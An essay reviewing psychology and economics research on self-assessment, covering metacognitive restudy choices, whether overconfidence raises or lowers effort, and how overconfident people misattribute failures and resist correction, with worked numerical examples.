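All these rules assume that people act on their self-assessments. Simply comparing judgements with choices doesn't test this well, because a student who knows a word badly usually believes this too. Fiedler and colleagues describe how Metcalfe and Finn separated what people knew from what they believed they knew in 2008. People studied half of a set of word pairs once and the other half three times, then took a test. In a second round they studied the first half three times and the second half once, so they studied every pair four times in total.

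People now recalled both halves equally well, but they were more confident about the pairs they had studied three times in the first round, presumably because they remembered doing better on those in the first test. When they chose what to restudy, they favoured the pairs they felt less sure of. The natural explanation is that their confidence guided these choices, since their actual recall did not differ between the halves. But they might also have chosen the pairs they remembered getting wrong, without judging how well they knew them now.

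Something similar happens in reasoning. In a 2011 study by Thompson and colleagues, which Ackerman recounts, people gave the first answer that came to mind, rated how right it felt, and then could reconsider it. The less right the answer felt, the longer they spent reconsidering and the more likely they were to change it. This fits the idea that people use a feeling of rightness to decide whether to think again. But the study measured that feeling without altering it, and harder problems could both make answers feel less right and take longer to reconsider.

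People don't always act on their judgements of what they know. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* gives the example of someone who readily says that they know 40 of 60 items poorly but is reluctant to restudy all 40, because restudying takes effort and giving a low rating does not. They might also underestimate how much restudying would help.

Asking people to judge their learning can also change what they do next. In an experiment in *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices*, people who had to judge how well they had learned unrelated word pairs remembered them less well and chose to restudy more of them. Judging may have taken attention away from learning, and people may have restudied to make up for it. Whatever the reason, experiments that ask for ratings may overstate how much people restudy when they aren't asked to rate their learning.

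### Whether greater accuracy improves results

People could act on their self-assessments without benefiting from more accurate ones. Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003) ran the best-known test of whether accuracy helps, in *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts*. Sixty-six students read six encyclopedia-style texts on subjects such as Norse settlements and naval warfare. One group wrote five keywords for each text after reading all six, a second wrote them immediately after each text, and a third wrote none. All the students rated how well they had understood each text and took a test. They were told only their total score, then chose which texts to reread, reread them, and took a longer test.

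The delay was meant to make the ratings more accurate. Immediately after reading, a student can list five keywords even for a text they barely followed, because the words are still fresh. Later, they have to rely on what they will still remember during the test, so they can write few keywords for a text they understood poorly. The ratings of the group that waited predicted their first test scores much better than the other groups' ratings did.

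That group also chose better which texts to reread. All three groups reread a similar number of texts, but students in that group more consistently picked the ones they had rated lower. The correlation between a student's rating of a text and the decision to reread it averaged −0.79, compared with −0.35 and −0.36 in the other groups. The table shows the average share of questions that students answered correctly.

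| Group | Reread texts, first test | Reread texts, second test | Other texts, first test | Other texts, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keywords after a delay** | 27% | 71% | 78% | 67% |
| **Keywords immediately** | 43% | 51% | 49% | 46% |
| **No keywords** | 44% | 57% | 55% | 60% |

The two columns of first-test scores show that students who had waited reread texts on which they had scored very badly and skipped those on which they had scored well, while the other two groups chose little better than at random. Overall first-test scores were about the same in all three groups. On new questions in the second test, the group that had waited got 66 per cent right, compared with 51 and 55 per cent in the other two.

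Thiede and colleagues conclude that more accurate monitoring led to better choices, which led to more learning, but better choices are probably not the only reason for the gain. The group that waited scored lowest on its reread texts in the first test but highest in the second, 14 and 20 points ahead of the other groups. Choosing the texts they understood least gave these students more room to improve, but it doesn't explain why they ended up knowing those texts better than the other students knew texts on which they had first scored 16 or 17 points higher.

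Recalling keywords after a delay may have made rereading more effective, or shown students which parts of a text to concentrate on. Some of the improvement could also be regression to the mean, since the first test had only six questions on each text. The difference between the groups in overall improvement was only just statistically significant.

*Metamemory monitoring and control following retrieval practice for text* (2014) reports that people who practised recalling a text predicted their memory more accurately than people who reread it. Both groups used their predictions to decide how long to restudy, and restudying helped the recall group more. This leaves the same question open, because the recall group may have divided their time better, or trying to recall the text may have prepared them to learn more when they restudied it.

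An experimenter could isolate the effect of choice by letting some students choose which texts to reread and giving others the texts that a similar student had chosen. If accurate monitoring helps by improving choices, students who judge their own learning poorly should benefit from rereading the texts that a more accurate student chose. If writing keywords also improves the rereading itself, students who had written them after a delay should still learn more from the same texts than students who had not.

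Most of the other evidence is correlational. *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* cites several papers, including one by Dunlosky and Rawson (2012), that link more accurate judgements to better results on later tests. The link alone doesn't show that accuracy improved the results, because students who know the material better also find it easier to judge what they know.

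### When greater accuracy made no difference

Thiede and colleagues review several studies that found no benefit from accurate monitoring. In a 1992 experiment by Begg and colleagues, people who judged their memory less accurately did better on the test, and the researchers concluded that monitoring contributes nothing valuable to memory. But everyone had the same time on every item, so people couldn't use what they knew about their own learning. Studies comparing age groups are also weak evidence against monitoring. Dunlosky and colleagues found that older adults judged their memory about as accurately as younger ones but remembered less. Both groups could still have benefited from judging it well.

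Even people who are free to choose what to study may gain little. According to *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*, Dunlosky and colleagues have shown that monitoring improves memory only under certain conditions, one of which is that restudying can make a substantial difference. For example, identifying the chapter they understand least is of little use to students if rereading it won't help them understand it better.

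Younger pupils may not act on their judgements at all, in which case making those judgements more accurate won't improve their choices. Thiede, Redford and colleagues (2012), in *Elementary School Experience with Comprehension Testing May Influence Metacomprehension Accuracy*, note that 12- and 13-year-olds in one earlier study chose texts to reread according to how well they thought they had understood them, but in another they did not do so consistently.

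Pupils would sometimes do well to ignore their own judgments of what they have understood. In two experiments that Thiede, Redford and colleagues cite, the average correlations between how well pupils of this age thought they had understood a text and how well they did when tested on it were −0.41 and −0.25. A pupil who reread the texts that seemed hardest would often have reread the ones they understood best, and might have done better by choosing texts at random.

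The pupils may have been judging themselves against the wrong kind of test. In a pilot study, Thiede, Redford and colleagues gave pupils one test on details in the text and another on what could be inferred from it. The pupils' predictions had an average correlation of 0.40 with their scores on the detail test and −0.37 with their scores on the inference test. They seem to have expected questions about details and predicted fairly well how they would do on those.

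Evidence from a school that regularly tested deeper understanding gives some support to this explanation. Pupils who had been there for years judged their comprehension more accurately than newcomers did, made better choices about which texts to reread, and understood more afterwards. Pupils were not randomly assigned to the school, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the explanation is right, simply telling pupils what kind of test to expect could improve their choices about what to study.

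## Whether overconfidence raises or lowers effort

An agent that works to a fixed target and overrates its progress stops too early. But a person who doubts that they can reach the target may never start, and overrating their ability might get them to try. So an accurate self-assessment may not be the most useful one.

Psychologists have debated this question in terms of self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can perform a task successfully. Bandura (1982), in *Self efficacy mechanism in human agency*, argued that knowledge and skill are not enough for a good performance, because people's beliefs about what they can do also affect their motivation. Cinks and Austers (2021), in *Success and Failure Effect on Self-Efficacy and Performance*, quote his view from 1977: "The stronger the perceived self-efficacy, the more active the efforts." On this account, people's belief in their ability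 affects whether they take on a task, how hard they try and how long they persist.

Control theory, which W. T. Powers set out in 1973, suggests that overconfidence lowers effort. It treats goal-directed behaviour in general as reducing the gap between where a person is and where they want to be, as when a student studies to reach a target. People who think highly of their ability see a smaller gap, so they have less reason to exert themselves, and they ease off after a success.

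### Different people, or one person at different times

*The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance* (Vancouver, Thompson and Williams, 2001) compared the two theories using Mastermind, a game in which players work out a hidden pattern of colours from feedback on their guesses. More confident players did better on average, and Vancouver's *Response to Bandura* gives the correlation as 0.54. But when a player was more confident than usual, their next game tended to go worse.

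Both results can hold at once. If one player usually scores about 80 and another about 60, the first will probably be more confident, and comparing them will link confidence with success. That comparison doesn't show what would happen if either player became more confident.

Bandura and Locke (2003), in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited*, replied that nine meta-analyses contradicted the negative finding. They also argued that people both close gaps between their performance and their goals and open new ones by setting harder goals, and that Mastermind is largely guesswork. Vancouver answers that some players were consistently better than others, which could not happen in a game of pure chance. That seems a fair answer. The meta-analyses are a weaker objection than their number suggests, since much of the evidence for self-efficacy compares different people, and able people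 tend to be both more confident and more successful.

Following one person over time removes that problem but introduces others. Suppose each player's results vary only by luck and their confidence follows their last result. Confidence and the next result would then have a correlation of about −0.14 when measured from each player's own average over eight games, because if one game is above that average, the others must on average be below it. A weak negative correlation can therefore appear even when confidence does no harm.

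Practice can create a false positive correlation in the same way, because people who get better at a task usually grow more confident too. *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain* (Sitzmann and Yeo, 2013) pooled studies that followed people over time. The average correlation between a person's confidence and their performance was 0.23, but it fell to 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero, after adjusting for a steady trend over time. The correlation between past performance and confidence was stronger, at about 0.4. A person's confidence therefore seems to depend on their past performance more than it affects their later performance. But an average near zero could also result from positive effects on some tasks and negative effects on others.

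Vancouver and Kendall (2006) looked at real exams in *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context*. About two days before each exam, students said what grade they would get if they took it immediately and how long they planned to study. When they felt better prepared than usual, they planned less study and got lower grades. The question's wording matters because a forecast of their actual grade would have included the benefit of the studying still to come.

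### Changing people's confidence at random

Testing the effect of confidence itself requires changing confidence without changing ability. In *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002) raised the confidence of 43 of 87 Mastermind players by having the computer report unusually quick wins. Those players did worse in the next game. In *Finding a Between-Person Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance*, Vancouver, Gullekson and colleagues (2014) raised confidence in some people but not others. The more confident group put less into each task and did it less well, but attempted more tasks. The negative effect therefore appears in comparisons between people as well as within one person.

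In *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive*, Beck and Schmidt (2018) asked online workers to divide 25 minutes between choosing stocks and solving mathematics problems, with a bonus for scoring 85 out of 100 across both. They told some workers, chosen at random, that they had scored 46 out of 50 in a practice round with the stocks, and told the rest that they had scored 22. Among the 74 people analysed, those told 46 spent an average of 10.2 minutes on the stocks, while those told 22 spent 11.6.

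Beck and Schmidt argue that easing off on one task can be sensible because it frees time for another. In their statistical model, easing off appeared to help people who would otherwise have spent too long on the stocks. But the two groups' total scores did not reliably differ, so there is stronger evidence that confidence changed how people divided their time than that the change helped them.

Cinks and Austers found that raising or lowering people's confidence had no reliable effect on their performance. They had 80 people shoot a wooden puck at a target area, then told half of them that they had beaten 50 per cent of earlier players and the other half that they had done worse than 50 per cent. The first group expected to land 44 shots in 100 and the second 36, but they then landed 41 and 45 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Cinks and Austers did not measure effort, and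 trying harder may do little to improve aim.

Economists have found that confidence can raise effort. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Looking at the Bright Side*, had people do a repetitive on-screen slider task and estimate their productivity. Some then learned their true productivity before working again for as long as they chose. Learning the truth made overconfident people lower their estimates and do less work. Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024), in *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, used easy or hard general knowledge quizzes to shift people's confidence before a team task. Overconfidence led people to work harder and leave less work to their teammates, and the teams earned more.

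### When ability multiplies effort and when it replaces it

*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) offers one explanation for these results. In its model, the effect of confidence on effort depends on whether ability makes effort more productive or less necessary.

Suppose a translator earns 10 points a page and loses 5*t*² points to effort over *t* hours of work, so that each hour is more tiring than the last. If she translates *a* pages an hour, then after *t* hours she is earning 10*a* points an hour and losing 10*t*, so she should stop after *a* hours. At four pages an hour, she should work four hours. If she believes she translates six pages an hour and doesn't count them until the end, she works six hours and produces 24 pages instead of 16. The overestimate raises her output by half but lowers her return, after subtracting effort, from 80 points to 60,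 because she loses more to effort in the last two hours than she earns.

A student who has 40 points, needs 60 to pass and gains 5 from each hour of study must study for four hours. If he believes he has 50, he studies for two hours and fails with 50. Ability substitutes for effort here because he gains nothing from scoring above the pass mark. Bénabou and Tirole call his response "coasting" and suggest that some people prevent it by playing down their past successes, for example by attributing good grades to luck.

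Confidence can raise effort in a pass-or-fail test if the student would otherwise give up. Suppose a student would score 35 now but believes she would score 25, and she is willing to study for at most six hours to pass. She thinks she needs seven hours, so she doesn't study. If someone convinces her that she would score 35, she studies for the five hours she needs and passes.

Fischer and Sliwka (2018), in *Confidence in Knowledge or Confidence in the Ability to Learn*, tested this kind of prediction. Participants took one test of what they knew and another of how well they memorised information. They knew that the scores they received for both tests had random errors added. They could then buy and memorise pieces of information before a final test that paid a fixed sum for reaching a threshold score. The errors made some participants more confident than others with the same ability, without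 the experimenters having to lie.

Greater confidence in their knowledge led people with below-average knowledge to invest more in learning and people with above-average knowledge to invest less. Their results in the final test moved the same way. Greater confidence in their ability to learn raised investment in both groups, though it improved the results only of those who had started with below-average knowledge. (It might not raise hours of study in the same way, since someone who expects to learn fast also expects to need less time for each piece of information.)

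### How much of the dispute this settles

Fischer and Sliwka's distinction suggests that the psychologists were partly arguing about different beliefs. Vancouver and Kendall asked students what grade they would get if tested immediately, which measured confidence in present knowledge. That confidence can make further study seem unnecessary. Bandura was concerned with people's belief in their ability to do what an outcome requires, which is closer to confidence that effort will work. A student can be confident of what they know now but doubt that more effort will help, or the reverse.

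Confidence can also make people more likely to start a task but quicker to stop working on it. Beck and Schmidt describe a 2008 experiment by Vancouver, More and Yoder in which people had up to ten seconds to click on a square moving around a screen. People were less confident of hitting small squares and skipped them more often, but allowed more time for the ones they attempted. Since small squares were harder to hit, these choices may have reflected fairly accurate judgments, so the experiment is weaker evidence about mistaken confidence than about confidence in general.

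The harder goals Bandura and Locke describe could reverse the effect of coasting. If the student who believes he is at 50 aims for 75 instead of 60, he will study for five hours instead of two. When told they had done well, Beck and Schmidt's participants raised their goals on the stock task from about 42 to 44 points out of 50, but still spent less time on it. Raising the goal prevents a drop in effort only if the goal rises by more than the person's estimate of what they can achieve without trying harder does.

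Whether confidence goes with more or less effort depends on time limits as well as on how ability combines with effort. In another of Beck and Schmidt's experiments, 70 students solved mathematics problems in six blocks and stated their confidence before each block. Some had an average of one minute per problem, while others had no limit. When students were 10 percentage points more confident than usual, those with the limit spent about 5 seconds less on each problem, while those without it spent about 12 seconds more. Both groups solved the same problems, so the difference must have come from what else they could do with their time. Beck and Schmidt assigned the time limits at random but not the confidence, so they cannot be sure that confidence caused either change.

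Researchers can fit the economic model to a result afterwards by deciding that ability must have multiplied effort or replaced it. Fischer and Sliwka provide the best evidence for the model because they derived both effects before testing them. The Mastermind experiments had no such prediction, so the model is only a plausible explanation for their results.

### What a useful overestimate costs

In the translator example, overconfidence led to more work but a worse return. Bénabou and Tirole explain how it could also improve the return if people put too much weight on the present. Suppose that when it is time to work, the translator gives her later earnings only two-thirds of the weight she gave them in advance. If she judges her speed accurately, she will stop after 2.67 hours instead of the four she intended. If she overestimates her speed by 50%, the two errors cancel out and she works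 four hours.

But she may also use the same estimate to decide whether to take the job. The table shows her hours, what she expects to gain when she chooses in advance, and what she actually gains, after subtracting the burden of effort. She correctly foresees that she will put too much weight on the present.

| Pages an hour she believes she can do | Hours worked | Gain she expects | Actual gain |
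|---|---|---|---|
| **4 (accurate)** | 2.67 | 71 | 71 |
| **4.4** | 2.93 | 86 | 74 |
| **6** | 4 | 160 | 80 |

If the translator was going to translate anyway, believing she can do six pages an hour earns her 9 points more than an accurate estimate would. But suppose someone offers her other work worth a fixed 150 points. Because she overestimates her speed, she expects 160 points from translating and turns the offer down. She earns 80 points, 70 fewer than the other work would have given her.

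If the other offer is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 200 points, a smaller overestimate, such as believing she can translate 4.4 pages an hour, leaves her about 1 point better off on average than an accurate belief, while believing she can translate six leaves her about 13 points worse off. With the smaller overestimate, she chooses wrongly only when the other offer is worth about as much as translating, so she loses few points, and she works harder whenever she translates. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch report that Compte and Postlewaite reached a similar conclusion in a 2004 model in which confidence improves performance. In that model, a moderately overconfident person does better because the improvement outweighs the occasional bad decision to take on a task.

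Even this small benefit disappears for people who don't put too much weight on the present and whose confidence doesn't directly affect their performance. They can only lose by overrating themselves. The experiments that found overconfidence raising effort therefore don't by themselves show that it was good for the people who worked harder. Bruhin and colleagues' teams earned more, but so did the translator in the example, whose extra pages still weren't worth the effort.

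An overestimate may also be hard to maintain deliberately. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people can make themselves more likely to forget bad news about their ability, but they know they do this. For example, a person might be equally likely to learn that their chance of success on a project is 70 per cent or 35 per cent. If they always forget the bad news, remembering none is not evidence that the news was good, so they must estimate their chance at the average, 52.5 per cent.

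If the project costs 30 points of effort, a person who gives later rewards two-thirds of their weight will attempt it when they think their chance of success is above 45 per cent. Someone who forgets their failures will attempt it after either good or bad news, for an average gain of 22.5 points, while someone who remembers everything will attempt it only after good news and gain 20 on average. If the project costs 36 points, either person will attempt it only when they think their chance is above 54 per cent. The person who forgets never tries, even when their real chance is 70 per cent, because they can't tell whether they had good news or forgot bad news. They gain nothing, while the person who remembers gains 17 on average.

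## How self-assessment helps or blocks the correction of errors

A person who forgets bad news about their ability loses the chance to learn from it. To correct an error, a person usually has to notice it, find its cause and change the answer or the method. Self-assessment affects each step. A student who did badly in an exam because rereading taught them little may know at once that it went badly but blame the examiner, or they may blame the rereading and still go back to it next term.

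### Noticing an error

Psychologists call people's ability to notice their own mistakes error monitoring. In *Metacognition in human decision-making*, Yeung and Summerfield review research on error monitoring and confidence. They conclude that both rely on processing that continues after the decision, and that both help people avoid repeating mistakes or committing too much time to a decision based on unreliable evidence.

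They also warn that nearly all this research concerns simple decisions made at a single moment. Someone who presses the wrong key makes the whole mistake in a fraction of a second, and only one key was right. A student following a poor revision plan makes no single move that feels wrong, so the same processes may not help them notice that the plan is poor.

People can sometimes adjust their behavior without a self-assessment they could report. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition*, describe evidence that people respond more cautiously after an error even when they don't know they made one. People also become more cautious after decisions they felt unsure about, even without feedback.

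Doubt can also lead people to look for information. Friedemann and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Desender, Boldt and Yeung in which confidence predicted whether people reviewed the evidence, and a 2021 study in which it predicted whether they asked for advice. Confidence still predicted these choices after the researchers controlled for accuracy, so people were not simply checking the decisions they had got wrong. Friedemann and colleagues infer that confidence has a causal effect on whether people seek information. That is plausible, but something else, such as how long the decision took, could both lower confidence and lead people to seek information.

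Animal experiments give more direct evidence of a causal role. Rats wait longer for a reward when they are more confident of getting it. When researchers temporarily disable brain regions that represent confidence, animals' waiting times depend less on confidence, or not at all.

If people recheck their answers mainly when they feel unsure, they will take longest to catch the mistakes they feel most confident about. They may need someone else to question those answers.

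### Why a person is unsure

Low confidence is a reason to check an answer, but checking won't always help. Recht and colleagues say that seeking information is useless when the doubt comes from noise in the agent's own judgment rather than from weak evidence.

Looking again can improve a judgement slightly if the noise differs from one look to the next. In the signal detection model, an observer who is right 60 per cent of the time after one look will be right about 64 per cent of the time after averaging two looks, and 69 per cent after four. If the same error recurs at every look, the observer stays at 60 per cent however often they look. A doctor who is unsure about a scan because she is exhausted can gain a little by reading it again if her attention wanders at random, but she gains nothing if tiredness makes her overlook the same kind of shadow each time.

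When she feels unsure about one scan, she can't tell from that alone whether the cause is tiredness or a blurred image. Comparing scans would help. If she feels unsure only about this one, the image is the more likely cause. If she also feels unsure about scans she normally finds easy, tiredness is more likely.

### Blaming the circumstances

A disappointing result may be due to the person or to their circumstances. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, show how an overconfident agent can misjudge the cause more and more as it gains experience. In their model, the agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees the resulting output, which depends on the action, the agent's ability, luck and an outside condition that the agent can't observe. The agent uses Bayes' rule to learn about the condition, but is certain that its ability is higher than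 it is.

Here is a simple case that leaves out luck:

output = ability + condition − 0.5 × |action − condition|.

Suppose the agent is a teacher, the condition is the level of her class, and the action is choosing the level of her lessons. Output is the class's average result, which suffers if the lessons are too hard or too easy. Her ability is 10, but she is certain it is 11. The class is at level 5, and at first she believes that it is.

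A teacher sets her lessons at level 5 and expects a result of 16, but gets 15. Since she doesn't question her ability, she concludes that the class is weaker than she thought. A class at level 4.33 would explain the result, because it would be weaker and the lessons would be slightly too hard for it. She makes her lessons easier to suit such a class, but they now suit the real class less well. The result falls again, and she takes this as further evidence that the class is weak.

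| Term | Level she believes the class is at, and teaches at | Result she expects | Result she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| **2** | 4.33 | 15.33 | 14.67 |
| **3** | 3.89 | 14.89 | 14.44 |
| **4** | 3.59 | 14.59 | 14.30 |
| **In the end** | 3 | 14 | 14 |

At level 3 she expects 14 and gets 14, so she has no reason to look for an error, even though she could have had 15. Heidhues and colleagues call this a stable belief. In the table, she judges the class only by the latest term, but they prove that, under certain conditions, an agent who learns from all its past results also ends up at the stable belief.

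She harms the class because she is free to act on what she has learned. If the syllabus had fixed her lessons at level 5, she would have wrongly settled on 4.33 as the class's level, but the results would have stayed at 15.

Higher stakes make the problem worse. If each level of mismatch lowered the result by 0.8 points instead of 0.5, she would end up believing that the class was at level 0, and its result would be 11. Her mistake about her own ability would still be only one point, but it would lower the class's result by four. In this model, larger losses don't help her correct the mistake, because she treats them as more evidence against the class.

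Underconfidence does much less harm. A teacher who believed her ability was 9 would at first get better results than she expected and credit the class. She would then pitch her lessons too high, get poorer results, and lower her estimate of the class again. She would settle on a level of 5.67 and a result of 14.67. Heidhues and colleagues show that, for this kind of output function, an underconfident agent never loses more than the amount it underrates itself by, while an overconfident agent's loss can be many times its overestimate.

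Misplaced blame is sometimes harmless. Suppose two people share a project, and the right amount of effort depends only on their combined ability, which is 15. One of them thinks his own ability is 11 when it is 10. He will conclude that his partner's ability is 4 instead of 5, which is unfair to the partner, but he has the total right and so works the right amount.

In the model, overconfidence can also make people leave too soon, as well as persist too long. Suppose another post is worth 14.5 points to the teacher. A teacher who judged her ability accurately would stay where she is and get 15. The overconfident teacher also stays at first, because she expects 16, but after the fourth term she expects less than 14.5 and leaves. If she blames her next class as well, she may move again. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that such moves help overconfidence last, because each new setting gives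 people something to learn about other than their own ability.

### How the teacher could find out

The teacher's results match her expectations only because she keeps teaching at the same level. If she went back to level 5 for a term, she would expect 13 and get 15. If her ability were really 11, no class level could explain both that 15 and the 14 she gets at level 3, so she would have to question one of her assumptions. But she expects the change to lower her result by a point, so she sees no reason to try it. An independent test of the class would also help, because she could no longer just assume that a weak class explained a poor result.

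The teacher's certainty about her ability is a strong assumption. She can't discover an error she considers impossible, just as Dawid's forecaster could not learn a pattern ruled out at the start. Heidhues and colleagues defend the assumption by citing psychologists who find people very reluctant to lower their opinion of themselves. They also describe a version in which the agent starts out unsure of its ability but overestimates its own contribution, and ends up with the same mistaken beliefs. As evidence that people overestimate their contributions, they cite a study in which spouses' estimates of their own shares of the housework typically added up to more than 100 per cent.

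The everyday evidence for the whole cycle is weaker. Heidhues and colleagues cite accounts of managers who respond to an employee's disappointing work by controlling the employee more closely and assigning duller tasks, which undermines the employee's motivation and leads to worse work. This resembles the teacher's mistake, but a manager who doesn't overrate themselves could start the same cycle by misjudging the employee.

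### Experiments on misplaced blame

In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022) based a game on the model. They gave 171 people, mostly students, an intelligence test and asked how well they thought they had done compared with others. Participants then tried to find a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. After each of their four guesses, they saw a score that depended on the number, on how well the guess matched it and on their actual rank in the test. In a control condition, the feedback did not depend on their guesses.

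Overconfident participants' guesses moved further and further from the correct number when those guesses affected the feedback, and the difference from the control condition was statistically reliable. The more participants overrated themselves, the further from the correct number they ended up. Unbiased participants found the number at once, as the model predicts.

The effect was smaller than predicted because some people changed their minds about their test performance. The share who judged it accurately rose from 7.6 to 25 per cent during the game. Still, almost 80 per cent of those who began overconfident stayed that way, even though they had tables showing which combinations of number and test performance, including the true one, fitted each score.

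Another 155 people played a version in which their score depended on somebody else's test performance. Participants who overrated that person were more willing to lower their opinion than people who overrated themselves, and the feedback misled them less. Underconfident people, by contrast, corrected their view more readily when the performance was their own. These differences are good evidence that people protect their self-image, since the arithmetic of the game was the same in both versions.

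Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020), in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, found less support for the theory. Their participants took five tests marked by a computer that gave credit for only some of the right answers. After each test, participants learned their mark but not how harsh the marker was. Overconfident participants thought the marker was harsher than others did, both after the first test and after the last, but their opinion of it did not reliably worsen in between. Marray and colleagues conclude that overconfident people blame the marker, but not because of how they learn.

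This may be less of a problem for the theory than they suggest. Suppose a student gets ten answers right and the marker credits eight. If she believes she got twelve right, she will conclude that the marker credits 67 per cent of right answers, when it really credits 80. If she tries just as hard on the next test, she will get eight marks again, and 67 per cent will still fit. Her opinion of the marker worsens further only if it makes her try less, and she may not try much less on a short test that pays for every mark. The same is true of the teacher with a fixed syllabus, whose error is no larger after ten terms than after one.

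The measure is also flawed. Marray and colleagues inferred what people thought of the marker from how much they bid to take another test with correct marking. Someone who thinks highly of their own answers will bid more, and so will seem to think the marker harsh. The difference between overconfident and other participants is therefore weak evidence that they had learned anything about the marker.

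### When confident people meet contrary evidence

Finding the cause of an error achieves little unless the person then changes their mind. High confidence makes people less likely to do so, and up to a point it should. Suppose two people see evidence that is three times as likely if their answer is wrong as if it is right. If they give the evidence its full weight, the one who was 95 per cent confident should fall to 86 per cent and keep the answer, while the one who was 60 per cent confident should fall to 33 per cent and change it. To show that confidence causes bias, researchers therefore have to show that confident people give contrary evidence less weight than it deserves.

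*Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments in which people watched a cloud of moving dots, said whether it was drifting left or right, and rated their confidence. They then saw a second cloud and answered again. The second cloud always drifted in the same direction as the first, so anyone who had been wrong should have used it to change their answer.

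In the first experiment, with 28 people, Rollwage and colleagues added dots moving in both the correct and the incorrect direction to some clouds. This raised average confidence by 2.4 percentage points without changing accuracy. People whose confidence rose more also tended to show a larger drop in how often they changed their minds (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation is strong, but it is based on differences between a small number of people, and the average rise in confidence was slight.

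In their second experiment, Rollwage and colleagues separated reasonable stubbornness from bias. They used a model in which people add up evidence over time until the total reaches a boundary for one answer or the other. A confident person might start closer to the boundary for their first answer, which is reasonable because they may have had better evidence for it. They might also add contrary evidence more slowly than supporting evidence, which would be bias. A mixture of the two fitted the choices and response times of 23 people, and the bias had the larger effect.

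In the third experiment, the researchers recorded the brain activity of 25 people and trained a program to predict each person's answers from it. They then used the program to track how the second cloud of dots affected that activity. After a confident answer, the activity followed the dots closely if they supported the answer and hardly at all if they contradicted it.

The design allows another explanation. Both clouds drifted in the same direction, so people saw contrary evidence only after a mistake. Part of whatever misled someone about the first cloud, such as a momentary tendency to see motion to the left, may have persisted during the second. In that case, the second cloud would have seemed to contradict confidently wrong people less than it did, because they had probably been badly misled. They might then appear to ignore the evidence even if they gave full weight to what they saw.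 The first experiment partly addresses this concern, since the extra dots changed confidence without changing accuracy.

Even a moderate bias can delay correction for a long time. The person who was 95 per cent confident should change their answer after three independent pieces of evidence like the one above. They will need six if they give each piece half its proper weight, and no amount will be enough if they give the evidence no weight, as the brain recordings come close to suggesting.

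### What clear feedback changes

The participants in these experiments never learned whether a particular answer was right. They saw only their total points after each block of trials, so they had to interpret the second cloud using the same perception and confidence that had produced the mistake.

An answer key leaves much less to interpret than a faint, noisy display. Suppose a key is wrong once in a thousand times and contradicts an answer that someone holds with 95 per cent confidence. Their confidence should fall to about 2 per cent. Even if they gave the key half its proper weight, it would fall to 38 per cent and they would change the answer. A bias strong enough to block correction when the evidence is a noisy display can therefore be far too weak to block it when the feedback is reliable. Clear feedback should also reduce people's confidence in a wrong answer most when they were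 very sure of it, because their confidence starts higher.

Clear feedback can also correct beliefs about ability. In the experiment by Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch, overconfident people lowered their estimates after learning their true productivity. The teacher in the example saw only a result that depended on both her ability and the level of the class, so she could blame either one.

### Managers who stayed overconfident

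Some people still overrate themselves after repeated, clear feedback. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers at a chain of food and drink stores. Each ran one store and competed every quarter in a ranking that decided their bonus, typically about 22 per cent of basic pay. After each quarter, every manager received a table of all the ranks and discussed it with a senior manager.

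Late in 2015, Huffman and colleagues offered managers about $22 for correctly predicting which fifth of the next ranking they would finish in. 47 per cent of the managers predicted a better result than they got, and 17 per cent predicted a worse one. Some of them may just have had a bad quarter, so the researchers also compared the predictions with a statistical forecast based on each manager's past results. Among the 77 managers with long enough records, 48 per cent were more optimistic than the forecast and 21 per cent were less optimistic.

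Managers with at least two years in the job predicted the right fifth 35 per cent of the time, about as often as newer managers (36 per cent). Managers may have had private information about their prospects, but this does not explain their optimism well. Huffman and colleagues assumed the pattern of private information that best fitted the predictions, and managers were still much too optimistic.

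Memory is a better explanation. The researchers asked managers to recall their rank in an earlier quarter, which they had learned roughly two months before. Those who had ranked near the top remembered it accurately. Among all managers, 56 per cent remembered a better rank than they had achieved and 24 per cent a worse one. On average, the rank they remembered was more than 30 places too high. Managers who remembered their rank as better than it was were also more likely to be overconfident about the next quarter.

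Huffman and colleagues suggest that managers distort their memories to think well of themselves, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model. But ordinary forgetting could produce much the same pattern. A manager who can't recall a rank exactly has to guess, and one who believes they are good will guess a good one. The overconfidence would then cause the flattering memory instead of resulting from it. This would also explain why top managers remembered accurately, since their guesses would be about right. Both accounts fit a laboratory study that Huffman and colleagues cite, in which people remembered feedback on an ability test accurately straight afterwards but too favourably a month later.

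Investors show the same pattern as managers. In three studies of about 900 investors, Fernbach and Walters (2021) found that people remembered their past investments as more successful than they were, and argue that this makes investors overconfident about future returns. Conlon mentions similar biases in people's memories and expectations of their own self-control.

Overconfidence can also last without distorted memory. *Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) proposes a model in which people start with correct expectations about their ability and update them rationally, yet some become persistently overconfident and others persistently underconfident. Persistent misjudgment is therefore not enough to show that people distort what they learn. The managers' memories are stronger evidence of distortion because the firm's records show what each manager had been told.

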